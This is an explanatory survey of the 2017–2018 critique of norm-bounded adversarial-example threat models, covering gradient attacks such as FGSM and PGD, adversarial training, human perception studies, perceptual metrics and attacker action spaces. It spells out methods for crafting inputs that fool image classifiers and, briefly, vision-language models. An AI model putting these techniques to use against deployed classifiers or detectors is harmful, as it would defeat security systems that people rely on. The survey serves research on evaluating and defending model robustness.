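# Critiques of norm-bounded threat models and the turn to unrestricted adversarial examples, 2017–2018

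## The norm-bounded attack and why researchers adopted it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine learning model err. In the best-known cases, the attacker alters the pixels of a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it a different label. Researchers first described this effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and for about five years most work on attacks and defences assumed an attacker who changes a given picture by no more than a fixed mathematical distance. In 2017 and 2018 several groups objected that this distance is a poor stand-in for what people perceive, and that real attackers have no reason to stay within it. They turned to attacks that used rotated and warped pictures, printed patches, recoloured and computer-generated images, and eventually any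 input at all.

The dispute concerns a threat model, which in security research means a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Researchers adopted the disputed model mostly for practical reasons, and the critics' objections are hard to understand without knowing those reasons.

### Small changes that flip a label

An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a label. Each pixel in a greyscale picture is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), while each pixel in a colour picture is three numbers. The classifier computes one number for each class, and because these add up to 1, people read them as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest number. Training adjusts the classifier's internal parameters to reduce a loss, which is large when the output is far from the correct label and small when it is close. To do this, the training procedure computes a gradient,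 which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. An attacker can use the same method with the parameters held fixed to compute how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Most attacks on classifiers start with this calculation.

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

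Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace attacks on classifiers to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by altering the text of an e-mail. An attack at that time could change every character. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that surprisingly small changes could make a neural network mislabel an image. They took an image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. An exact search is too hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the label l, and adjusted the weight until they had about the smallest change that worked. They found such a change for every image and every network they tried. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier,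 labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", although the alterations were very hard to see.

Random noise has no comparable effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to MNIST digits that a person could hardly read them, the model still classified 51% correctly. Their optimised changes were roughly a sixteenth of that size and reduced accuracy to zero. Digits altered to cause errors in one model also caused errors in others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

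All this assumed that a change too small to see does not normally alter what a picture shows, which Szegedy and colleagues took as more or less obvious. On that assumption, if such a change alters the network's answer, the network is wrong.

### Norms, balls and the attacker's problem

"Small" needs a measure, and the field settled on the Lp norms. Write the change to each pixel as a list v with entries v₁ to vₙ. Then

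‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three widely used Lp norms. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes (it is a special case, since the formula does not cover p = 0). The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

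The choice of norm can determine which of two changes to an image counts as larger. Turning one pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST digit from black to white is a change of size 1 under all three norms. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 instead has an L0 size of 784 and an L2 size of 2.8, but an L-infinity size of only 0.1. Carlini and Wagner did not judge which norm is best and wrote that none measures human perception perfectly. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) observe that researchers still regularly default to p = 1, 2 or infinity without investigating the choice further.

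The attacker's budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm that a change may have. The norm ball around an image is the set of all inputs within ε of it. Under L-infinity, the most studied case, the "ball" is a box, because each pixel can move up or down by ε independently of the others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defences, fixed the L-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every pixel by up to eight steps.

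Szegedy and colleagues had asked for the smallest change that succeeds. Later work mostly fixed the budget first and asked for the most damaging change within it. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker's problem is to find the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where L is the loss. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong label will do; a targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label, and minimises the loss for that label instead. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, parameters included, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send the model queries, or has no access to it at all and must build the attack on some other model and hope that it carries over.

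The cheapest approximate solution comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

They also proposed an explanation for why such a crude step works. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If n pixels each move by ε in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum rises by εmn. The L-infinity size of the change is ε however many pixels there are, but its effect grows with their number, so tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one such step raised a network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong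 answers was 97.6%.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for a stronger attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and after each step it moves any pixel that has left the ball back to the edge. They restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended at very similar losses, which they took as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

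Researchers usually score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every change in the ball. The ball includes making no change, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Nobody can check every point of a ball in hundreds of dimensions, and computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still labels correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that the result is an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. This bound was often far above the true value. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

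### Why the field settled on the ball

Scoring an attack requires knowing the correct label for the attacked image. If an attacker redraws a 3 until it is an 8, a model that answers "8" has made no mistake. Within a small enough ball around an image that a person has labelled, every input has the same label as the original, so no one needs to label the attacked images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described this approach in 2014, when they wrote that adversarial training replaces the human labeller with "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Gilmer and colleagues call it label propagation.

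The norm bound saves a great deal of human labour. Mądry and colleagues' most intensive attack on MNIST ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting positions, which makes 2,000 altered versions of every test image, and no person had to look at any of them. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest without a norm ball, in which a panel of people had to examine each submitted image and agree on what it showed. Because of the labour this required, the organisers planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team.

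A perturbed image can be assumed to keep its original label only if ε is small, and how small is a matter of judgement. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. Commonly used budgets such as 8/255 are well above that limit, and are justified instead by the expectation, which Croce and colleagues state as their criterion, that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. For MNIST, researchers used values up to 0.3, nearly a third of the range. Such a large budget is easier to defend on MNIST because almost every pixel is either black or white and people can still read the digits. The assumption fails above 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues point out, because an attacker can then turn any image into a uniform grey.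 An earlier paper had nonetheless reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

A fixed ball also made claims about defences testable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a proposed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture or tamper with the network's parameters. Given a claim such as "this model keeps 46% accuracy against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255", another group can try to break it under the same conditions and compare the figure with that of a rival defence.

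None of this requires the ball to describe an actual attacker, and by one account its originators did not intend it to. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that whatever solved it would also work on harder problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so the account is first-hand, though it came four years later. By then the toy problem had become the field's usual test. Gilmer and colleagues found the same setup in well over fifty papers on defences, many of which cited security as their motive, and called its conditions the "standard rules". Under these rules, the attacker receives a starting image drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most ε in some Lp norm, and wins if the model mislabels it.

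### Adversarial training

The most successful defence, adversarial training, also relied on the norm ball. It trains a model on attacked inputs generated during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did this with their one-step attack and cut the error rate on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues restated the idea as two opposing optimisations, in which the trainer chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in the ball. In practice the trainer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, keeps the original labels, updates the parameters on the attacked versions, and repeats. On MNIST, at ε = 0.3, their network reached 98.8% accuracy on unmodified images and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack they tried. CIFAR10 was harder, and at a budget of 8/255 the figures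 were 87.3% and 45.8%. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unmodified CIFAR10 images, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by about eight points. They called the CIFAR10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". Adversarial training also depends on carrying over the original labels, because it creates new images at every step and needs a correct label for each.

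### From 2017 to the present

The main objections followed within fifteen months of this result:

- **June 2017:** Mądry and colleagues publish adversarial training with PGD.
- **December 2017:** Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, attack classifiers by turning and shifting pictures.
- **July 2018:** Gilmer and colleagues publish their critique of the standard rules.
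- **September 2018:** Brown and colleagues propose a contest open to any unambiguous image.

The first work on smooth warps, printed patches, colour changes and generated images belongs to the same two years.

The norm ball is still a common test. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, define an attack as maximising the loss within an Lp ball, and report that their best model keeps about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.20. The perturbation budgets have hardly changed either. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Under attack, the robust models it covers score 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 and 26% to 64% on ImageNet.

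## Whether pixel distance matches what people see

The norm ball lets researchers skip labelling attacked images only if the distance between two images reflects how similar they look to people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split that assumption into two claims. The first is that a small distance is necessary for similarity, meaning that every altered image that looks like the original lies within ε of it. The second is that a small distance is sufficient, meaning that every altered image within ε looks like the original.

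The two claims can fail separately. If necessity fails, some images that look like the original lie outside the ball, where an attacker can use them but adversarial training hasn't covered them. If sufficiency fails, the ball contains images that show something else. Adversarial training gives those images the original label too, so it trains the model to misclassify them.

### A worked example

In a greyscale image where every pixel is either 0 (black) or 1 (white), a white bar 4 pixels wide and 12 tall looks roughly like a printed "1". Moving the bar one pixel to the right turns a column of 12 pixels black on its left side and a column of 12 white on its right. These 24 pixels each change by 1, so the L0 distance is 24 and the L2 distance is √24, or about 4.90.

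Erasing the 12-pixel stroke at the lower left of an 8 drawn in thin strokes turns it into a 9. The L0 distance is 12 and the L2 distance is √12, or about 3.46. Both are smaller than the distances for the shifted bar, which most people would overlook, even though erasing the stroke changes the digit. The L-infinity distance is 1 in both cases, so that norm does not distinguish the two changes. An L2 budget of 5 covers the shifted bar but also lets an attacker erase the stroke, while a budget of 3 rules out both.

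Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how far something has moved. Once the bar has shifted by 4 pixels, it no longer overlaps its old position, so 96 pixels have changed and the L2 distance is about 9.80. The L2 distance stays the same if the bar moves any further.

Real digits behave similarly. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, excluding 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair under L0 was a 3 and a 7, which differ in 63 pixels and have an L2 distance of 4.86. A 7 and a 9 were 3.21 apart under L2, closer than the bar is to its shifted copy. Goodfellow used such pairs to argue against L2. Under L-infinity, both pairs are almost as far apart as two images can be, which is one reason that norm became the usual choice.

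### Images that look alike but lie far apart

Small rotations and shifts give the clearest evidence that two images can look alike without being close in pixel distance. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted slightly. A person still sees the same dog and the same horse, though a classifier labelled them "cat" and "truck". The change altered at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers in each image. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of 1, both far above any usable perturbation budget.

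Image compression engineers had met the same problem long before. *Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) examined the average of the squared pixel differences between two images. This measure equals the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixels, so two images with the same mean squared error are equally far from the original under L2. Wang and Bovik distorted a photograph of Einstein in several ways. Shifting it slightly left or right gave errors of 873 and 871, and small rotations gave 590 and 577, though the loss of perceived quality was negligible in both cases. Blurring it gave an error of only 308.

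Six of the distorted versions had nearly the same error, between 306 and 313, so they were almost the same L2 distance from the original photograph, but they clearly differed in quality. One was slightly brighter than the original and another had more contrast, and both looked fine. The others were noisy, speckled, blurred or badly compressed.

Wang and Bovik explained this by noting that an Lp norm depends only on the sizes of the pixel differences, and not on where in the image they fall, what was there before, or whether a pixel became lighter or darker. For example, adding a constant to every pixel makes a photograph a little brighter, while adding the same constant with a random sign at each pixel covers it in noise. Both results are the same distance from the original under every Lp norm.

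An image can also change visibly and still show the same thing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which six people labelled photographs from ten ImageNet classes under a geometric mask that had been among the most effective attacks on some of the models. The participants stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. Even a perfect measure of visual similarity would place the masked images far from the originals, so a threat model that requires similar appearance is too narrow for a defender who cares about the label.

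### Images that lie close but look different

By 2018 the argument that a small pixel distance is not necessary for two images to look alike was already familiar, so Sharif and colleagues tested whether it is sufficient. They recruited 399 people in the United States through an online platform and ran one study for each of the three common norms. They gave the original and altered versions to separate groups and asked what each image showed, rather than asking how similar the images were, because images can be similar in many ways. If the groups disagreed, the two versions could not be perceptually similar.

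Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw unmodified images, another saw images altered to fool a classifier but not people, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool both. The classifiers were the two adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had published, which were then among the hardest to attack.

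For the L0 study, the team started from 75 MNIST digits. An automated attack succeeded on 68 of them, changing 4.90% of the pixels on average. A team member made the versions meant to fool people by hand in a photo editor, watching the network's output while drawing, and changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784. The L2 and L-infinity studies used 100 CIFAR-10 images each, and software produced both altered versions. It raised the images' SSIM (structural similarity index), a measure of how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and local pattern, to keep them recognisable, or lowered it to make them hard to recognise, within the same limit on pixel distance.

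| Norm | Size of change | Participants | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, altered to fool the model only | Accuracy, altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | about 4.5–4.9% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The most extreme result came from the L0 study, where a majority vote of the participants got none of the hand-edited digits right. Their average confidence was still 4.19, compared with 4.47 for the unmodified digits. People saw a different digit rather than a damaged image that confused them. In the other two studies, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many of those images had become hard to read rather than turned into something else.

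Sharif and colleagues acknowledge most of their studies' limits. The studies covered two datasets and two networks, and the images were only 28 pixels across for the digits and 32 for the photographs, although participants also saw enlarged copies. Hand-editing images shows what the ball contains, but not what an ordinary attack would find in it, and the researchers did not dispute that published adversarial examples could be imperceptible. They also accepted that a lower ε might restore sufficiency, though it might also prevent attacks on the model from succeeding.

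The last point matters a lot for two of the three results. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is more than three times the 8/255 that later became standard, and even the images meant to fool only the model lowered people's accuracy by 12 points. The L2 budget of 6 is also large, since changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74. The experiments showed that the ball is too big at those sizes, but left open whether it is too big at the sizes defences now use.

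### When people first notice a change

A smaller radius would not help if the ball has the wrong shape. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested the shape directly by measuring when a change to an image becomes just noticeable. If some Lp norm matches human vision, all just-noticeable changes to a given image should have the same size under that norm, whatever that size is.

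They used three photographs common in this research, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and altered each in ten ways. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step and stopped when they first saw a difference. The researchers included four trials with a sudden, obvious change and excluded anyone who missed one, which left 42 of the 68 participants.

Testing every value of p separately would be impossible, so Sen and colleagues compared two changes that are equal under all of them. Each altered 288 red values in the cat photograph by the same amount a. For any p above 0, such a change has the size

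a · 288^(1/p)

regardless of which values it affects. In one version the 288 values were scattered at random, and in the other they lay around the cat's eyes. If any of these norms matched perception, people would notice both at the same a. The median was 62 for the scattered dots and 37 for the eyes, a difference very unlikely to be chance (p-value of about 0.00001). The L0 norm fails for a simpler reason, since it is 288 at every strength and so cannot explain why people notice the change at one strength but not at another.

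Other comparisons gave similar results. On the panda image, people noticed a median change of 31 when it affected all three colour channels of 96 pixels, but needed 57.5 when the same number of changed values affected only red. They also noticed a brightness change in a large central square sooner than a change to the whole picture, probably because the square had visible edges. Of the measures studied, the 3-norm came closest to the human data, though it still varied widely, and almost no attacks or defences use it. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, about half of them because earlier papers had.

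Three photographs are a small sample, but one clear counterexample refutes a claim about all images. The larger limitation is that participants could look back at the original at any time, which a person inspecting a suspicious image usually cannot do. Testing whether people notice a change is also much stricter than testing whether they mislabel the image, because someone who sees a few odd red dots near a cat's eye still calls it a cat.

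*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a small study that shows the same mismatch with modern attacks on large vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Ten people each looked at 40 attacked images, ten from each of four attacks, all with an L-infinity budget of 16 steps out of 255. When asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered, they chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. In a separate test with a budget of 8 steps, people who knew they were looking for alterations identified 27.4% of the altered images from the newest attack.

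### Changes inside the ball that alter the correct label

If the ball contains images of other things, a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball must be wrong about some of them. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) turned this into an attack in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Their attacker alters an image so that its correct label changes but the model's answer does not, the reverse of the usual attack. They called the results invariance-based adversarial examples, because the model fails to respond to a change that matters.

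One illustration starts with an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball. Noise with an L2 norm of 24.3 is nearly invisible when added to it, but replacing the ball with a strawberry takes a smaller change, with a norm of 23.2. A model that gives the photograph the same label under every change of up to 24.3 must therefore also label the strawberry a tennis ball.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The L0 version of their attack takes an MNIST digit, say an 8, and compares it with training digits from other classes, each slightly rotated, shifted, sheared or resized to fit. It picks the closest match, perhaps a 3, and marks the pixels where the two differ substantially. It then groups those pixels into clusters, applies different combinations of them to the 8, and uses a generative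 model to choose the result that looks most like a real 3. Successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average. The simpler L-infinity version moves every pixel as far towards the target digit as the perturbation limit allows.

Tramèr and colleagues had forty people label the altered digits, and counted a success when at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The automated attack succeeded on 21% of digits at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the budget, and succeeded on 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. For L0, Tramèr and colleagues report a success rate of 55%. The 2019 paper gives 55% in its table but 48 out of 100 in its text. Only the 48 adds up to 100 with the 34 digits that kept their label and the 18 on which people did not agree.

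Real defences used these budgets. One came with a proof that it labels at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer will not change within that budget, and for many of these digits the answer should change.

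Jacobsen and colleagues show how a defence can resist small perturbations but miss changes that matter to people, using the example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Almost all MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so an L-infinity attacker with a budget below 0.5 can hardly affect what the network receives. But the rounding also deletes a grey stroke of brightness 0.4, even if a person can see that the stroke turns a 1 into a 4. Tramèr and colleagues tested defended models on digits altered to change the label a person would give. Every defended model agreed with people less often than an undefended network did, and models trained with larger budgets did worse.

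The example of the bar and the 8 shows why no single radius avoids this problem. If the training ball is too small to include the shifted bar, the model may still mislabel it, but if the ball is large enough to include it, the model also learns to ignore the missing stroke. Tramèr and colleagues prove more generally that any distance that sometimes puts a different object closer than a harmless variation forces a choice between these two errors.

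MNIST is a favourable case for this argument because researchers had trained models to resist unusually large changes to its images. Under the smaller budgets common for colour photographs, an image might well keep its label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a model that achieved the best result at the time, labelling 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three people then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong.

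People correctly labelled only about 64% of the attacked images that fooled the model. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. The researchers classed 727 images as invalid because too few labellers could recognise the original class. They also counted the answers of GPT-4, a large language model that accepts images. For 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the model, because the images had come to look like the wrong class. Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49%.

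The 90% figure is a rough estimate. All three labellers belonged to the research team, and nobody checked the 7,371 images that the model had labelled correctly. The test set also contained only images on which the attack had already fooled a strong model, including some that were hard to identify before the attack. Even so, the finding answers the objection that Sharif and colleagues left open. For some thumbnails, a perturbation limit of 8/255 is too large, and a perfect score on the benchmark would require a model to disagree with people.

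The strength of the defence helps explain why this took so long to emerge. A faint pattern that means nothing to a person is enough to fool an ordinary network. Most such patterns fail against a well-defended network, so an attack that succeeds is more likely to have altered something a person would also use to recognise the image. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that changes made by attacking robust networks fool people more easily.

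Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a similar effect with a different defence, which combines predictions from several resolutions of the same image. Fort attacked it with changes of up to 8/255 and showed a lecture audience two of the images that fooled the model, along with a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience mistook an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. This is an anecdote about two images, but it fits the CIFAR-10 study. It is less clear how often this happens with larger photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case where a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and both are ImageNet classes.

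Despite shared mistakes of this kind, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that norm-bounded training has only partly taught models to divide up images as people do. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each model matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

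The chance-level average follows from the design, because when two models give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The design did not guarantee that all four models would do equally badly. The fairer comparison is with 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

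### SSIM and LPIPS as substitutes

An obvious remedy is to keep the ball but measure it with something closer to human vision. SSIM was the natural first candidate. It compares small matching windows of two images, x and y, and multiplies three terms for each window:

- **Brightness:** (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁), where μ is the average pixel value in the window.
- **Contrast:** (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂), where σ is the standard deviation.
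- **Structure:** (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃), where σₓᵧ measures how far the pixels in the two windows rise and fall together.

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by values near zero. Identical images score 1, and the score for a whole image is the average over its windows.

SSIM fixes some faults of pixel distance. Wang and Bovik's Einstein images are all the same pixel distance from the original, but the brighter one scored 0.987 on SSIM, the one with more contrast 0.928, and the noisy one 0.576. SSIM still compares pixels at matching positions, though, so it handles movement badly. The two shifted photographs scored about 0.40, below all the visibly damaged images. A variant called CW-SSIM, which compares wavelet patterns and tolerates small movements, raised both to 0.933.

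Two images can also have a high SSIM and show different content. Sharif and colleagues found a pair of images of two different animals that scored 0.89, while one of those images and a noisy copy of itself scored 0.77. Replacing one actor's face with another's gave a score of 0.95. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) adds that the index barely responds to some differences in colour, and can be close to 1 along edges where the error is large. An attacker could exploit these weaknesses by recolouring an object or hiding changes along its outlines. Because SSIM has a gradient, an attacker who does not know about the weaknesses in advance can still find them with a search that changes the image while keeping the score high.

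LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the hand-written formula with a neural network. It passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs and records the activations (the numbers the network computes) at several inner layers. It scales the activations, takes the squared differences between the two images, weights them, averages them over the positions in the image and adds up the layers. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS depends less than SSIM on exact pixel positions. Later researchers trained models against attacks limited by LPIPS distance.

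Adversarial examples fool the type of network that LPIPS uses, and an attacker can compute the gradient of LPIPS as easily as that of a classifier. The attacker can abuse this in two ways. One is to make a change that people can hardly see but that moves the activations a long way, so that an image that looks almost the same falls outside the budget. Sen and colleagues measured something close to this, using the last hidden layer of a single classifier rather than LPIPS itself. On the macaw photograph, just-noticeable random dots moved that layer by a median of 1.8, while a just-noticeable adversarial change moved it by 13.6. Of all the measures they compared, distance in this layer fitted the human data worst.

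The other way to fool a perceptual distance is to change what the image shows while keeping the network's activations nearly the same, so that an image of a different object falls inside the budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which such collisions were common in the inner layers of ordinary networks, and evidence that they are harder to find in the output layer of adversarially trained ones. A perceptual distance built on a robust network might therefore be harder to fool, but it would not measure any differences that the network had learned to ignore.

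Combining several measures does not solve the problem. Sharif and colleagues point out that requiring an image to pass two tests excludes every look-alike that fails either one, while accepting an image that passes any of several tests admits every image that passes one but looks different to people. They also considered setting a separate radius for each image, which would need some automatic way to choose it.

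Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing pixel distance with one that perfectly matches human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They define a distance as aligned with human labels if any image is always closer to images of its own class than to images of any other. With such a distance, anyone could label a new image without error by taking one labelled example of each class and copying the label of the nearest. The proof does not rule out a useful approximation, but an attacker will look for the places where the approximation fails.

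The remaining option is to ask people. Sharif and colleagues recommended that researchers run human studies alongside any formula, and *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for such studies of unrestricted adversarial examples. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) used human judgements inside the attack, in place of an Lp norm. Its search found an adversarial image in few enough rounds to make the human labour practical.

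## What real attackers are free to do

Even a perfect measure of visual similarity would help a defender only if attackers needed their inputs to look like some original. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that they do. They argued that anyone who studies adversarial examples for security reasons should be able to name a real system, an attacker with a reason to fool it, and the inputs the attacker could submit. They worked through about a dozen cases and found none in which the attacker's changes had to be imperceptible.

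Older research on spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion had long started from real attackers, and Gilmer and colleagues exempted much of it from their criticism. Their scheme extends one by Barreno and colleagues, who had distinguished a spammer who wants to get any advertisement past a filter from one who must deliver a particular message. Barreno and colleagues also weighted some errors more heavily than others, which Gilmer and colleagues simplified by counting each output as either right or wrong. In a review of the field, Biggio and Roli had described how the newer work on small image changes developed with little connection to this older research.

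Gilmer and colleagues cited a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as a good example of the older approach. Spammers were deliberately misspelling the words that filters looked for, so the three researchers designed a classifier that could cope with misspellings. A determined spammer could still have evaded it, but it addressed a tactic spammers were actually using.

### Five action spaces

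An attacker's action space is the set of inputs the attacker is able and willing to submit. Gilmer and colleagues described five action spaces, which differ in where the attack starts and what requirements the finished input must meet.

| Action space | Who picks the starting point | What the submitted input must satisfy | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Chance: the attacker receives a random example from the data | People cannot tell it from the starting point | None found |
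| Content-preserving perturbation | Chance, in the same way | It still clearly shows the same thing, such as the same person | Pirated pay-per-view stream |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker, who may also build the input from scratch | It looks or sounds to people like a real input | Voice assistant; guarded entrance |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker, who may also build the input from scratch | It carries a certain kind of content or a working payload | Spam; malware |
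| Unconstrained input | The attacker, who may also build the input from scratch | Nothing | Stolen phone |

Some attackers must preserve the content of a specific input, while others can use any input that has the required content. An attacker who must preserve the content of a photograph of one person can crop, recolour or deface it, but it has to remain a photograph of that person. An attacker who only needs a picture of a cat can use any cat, and can try another picture if the model gets the first one right. The content doesn't have to be visible. Malware, for example, has to do its damage when it runs, but it doesn't matter what its code looks like.

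Every indistinguishable change also preserves content, and an unconstrained attacker can submit anything that the others can. A defence that works against the unconstrained attacker therefore works against all of them, but a defence against indistinguishable changes may fail against an attacker with more freedom. The norm-bounded game is closest to the first row of the table, because the norm ball imperfectly approximates the set of changes people cannot see.

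Some attackers are further limited by having to work with physical objects. Gilmer and colleagues treated these limits separately and used a disguise to explain why. Someone who puts on a mask starts with a bare face, but the distance between the face and the mask matters only if the defender saw the face beforehand. Otherwise the attacker can look like anyone, as long as nobody notices the mask.

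### Goals, knowledge and who moves first

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to specify the attacker's action space as part of a threat model, along with whether the attack is targeted, whether it is white-box or black-box, and how many queries the attacker can send. They assumed that the attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. If the attacker could reach the same goal more easily without causing an error, they took it as a sign that a game about adversarial examples leaves out something important about the system's security.

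They gave more attention to the order of play, which many papers on defences left unclear. Suppose that spammers use the same trick whatever filter they face. Their messages then follow a fixed pattern, and a defender can collect some of them and train a new filter on them, which is a large advantage. If the spammers can study the filter first and fit each message to it, the pattern changes with every new filter, and earlier messages are a poor guide to later ones.

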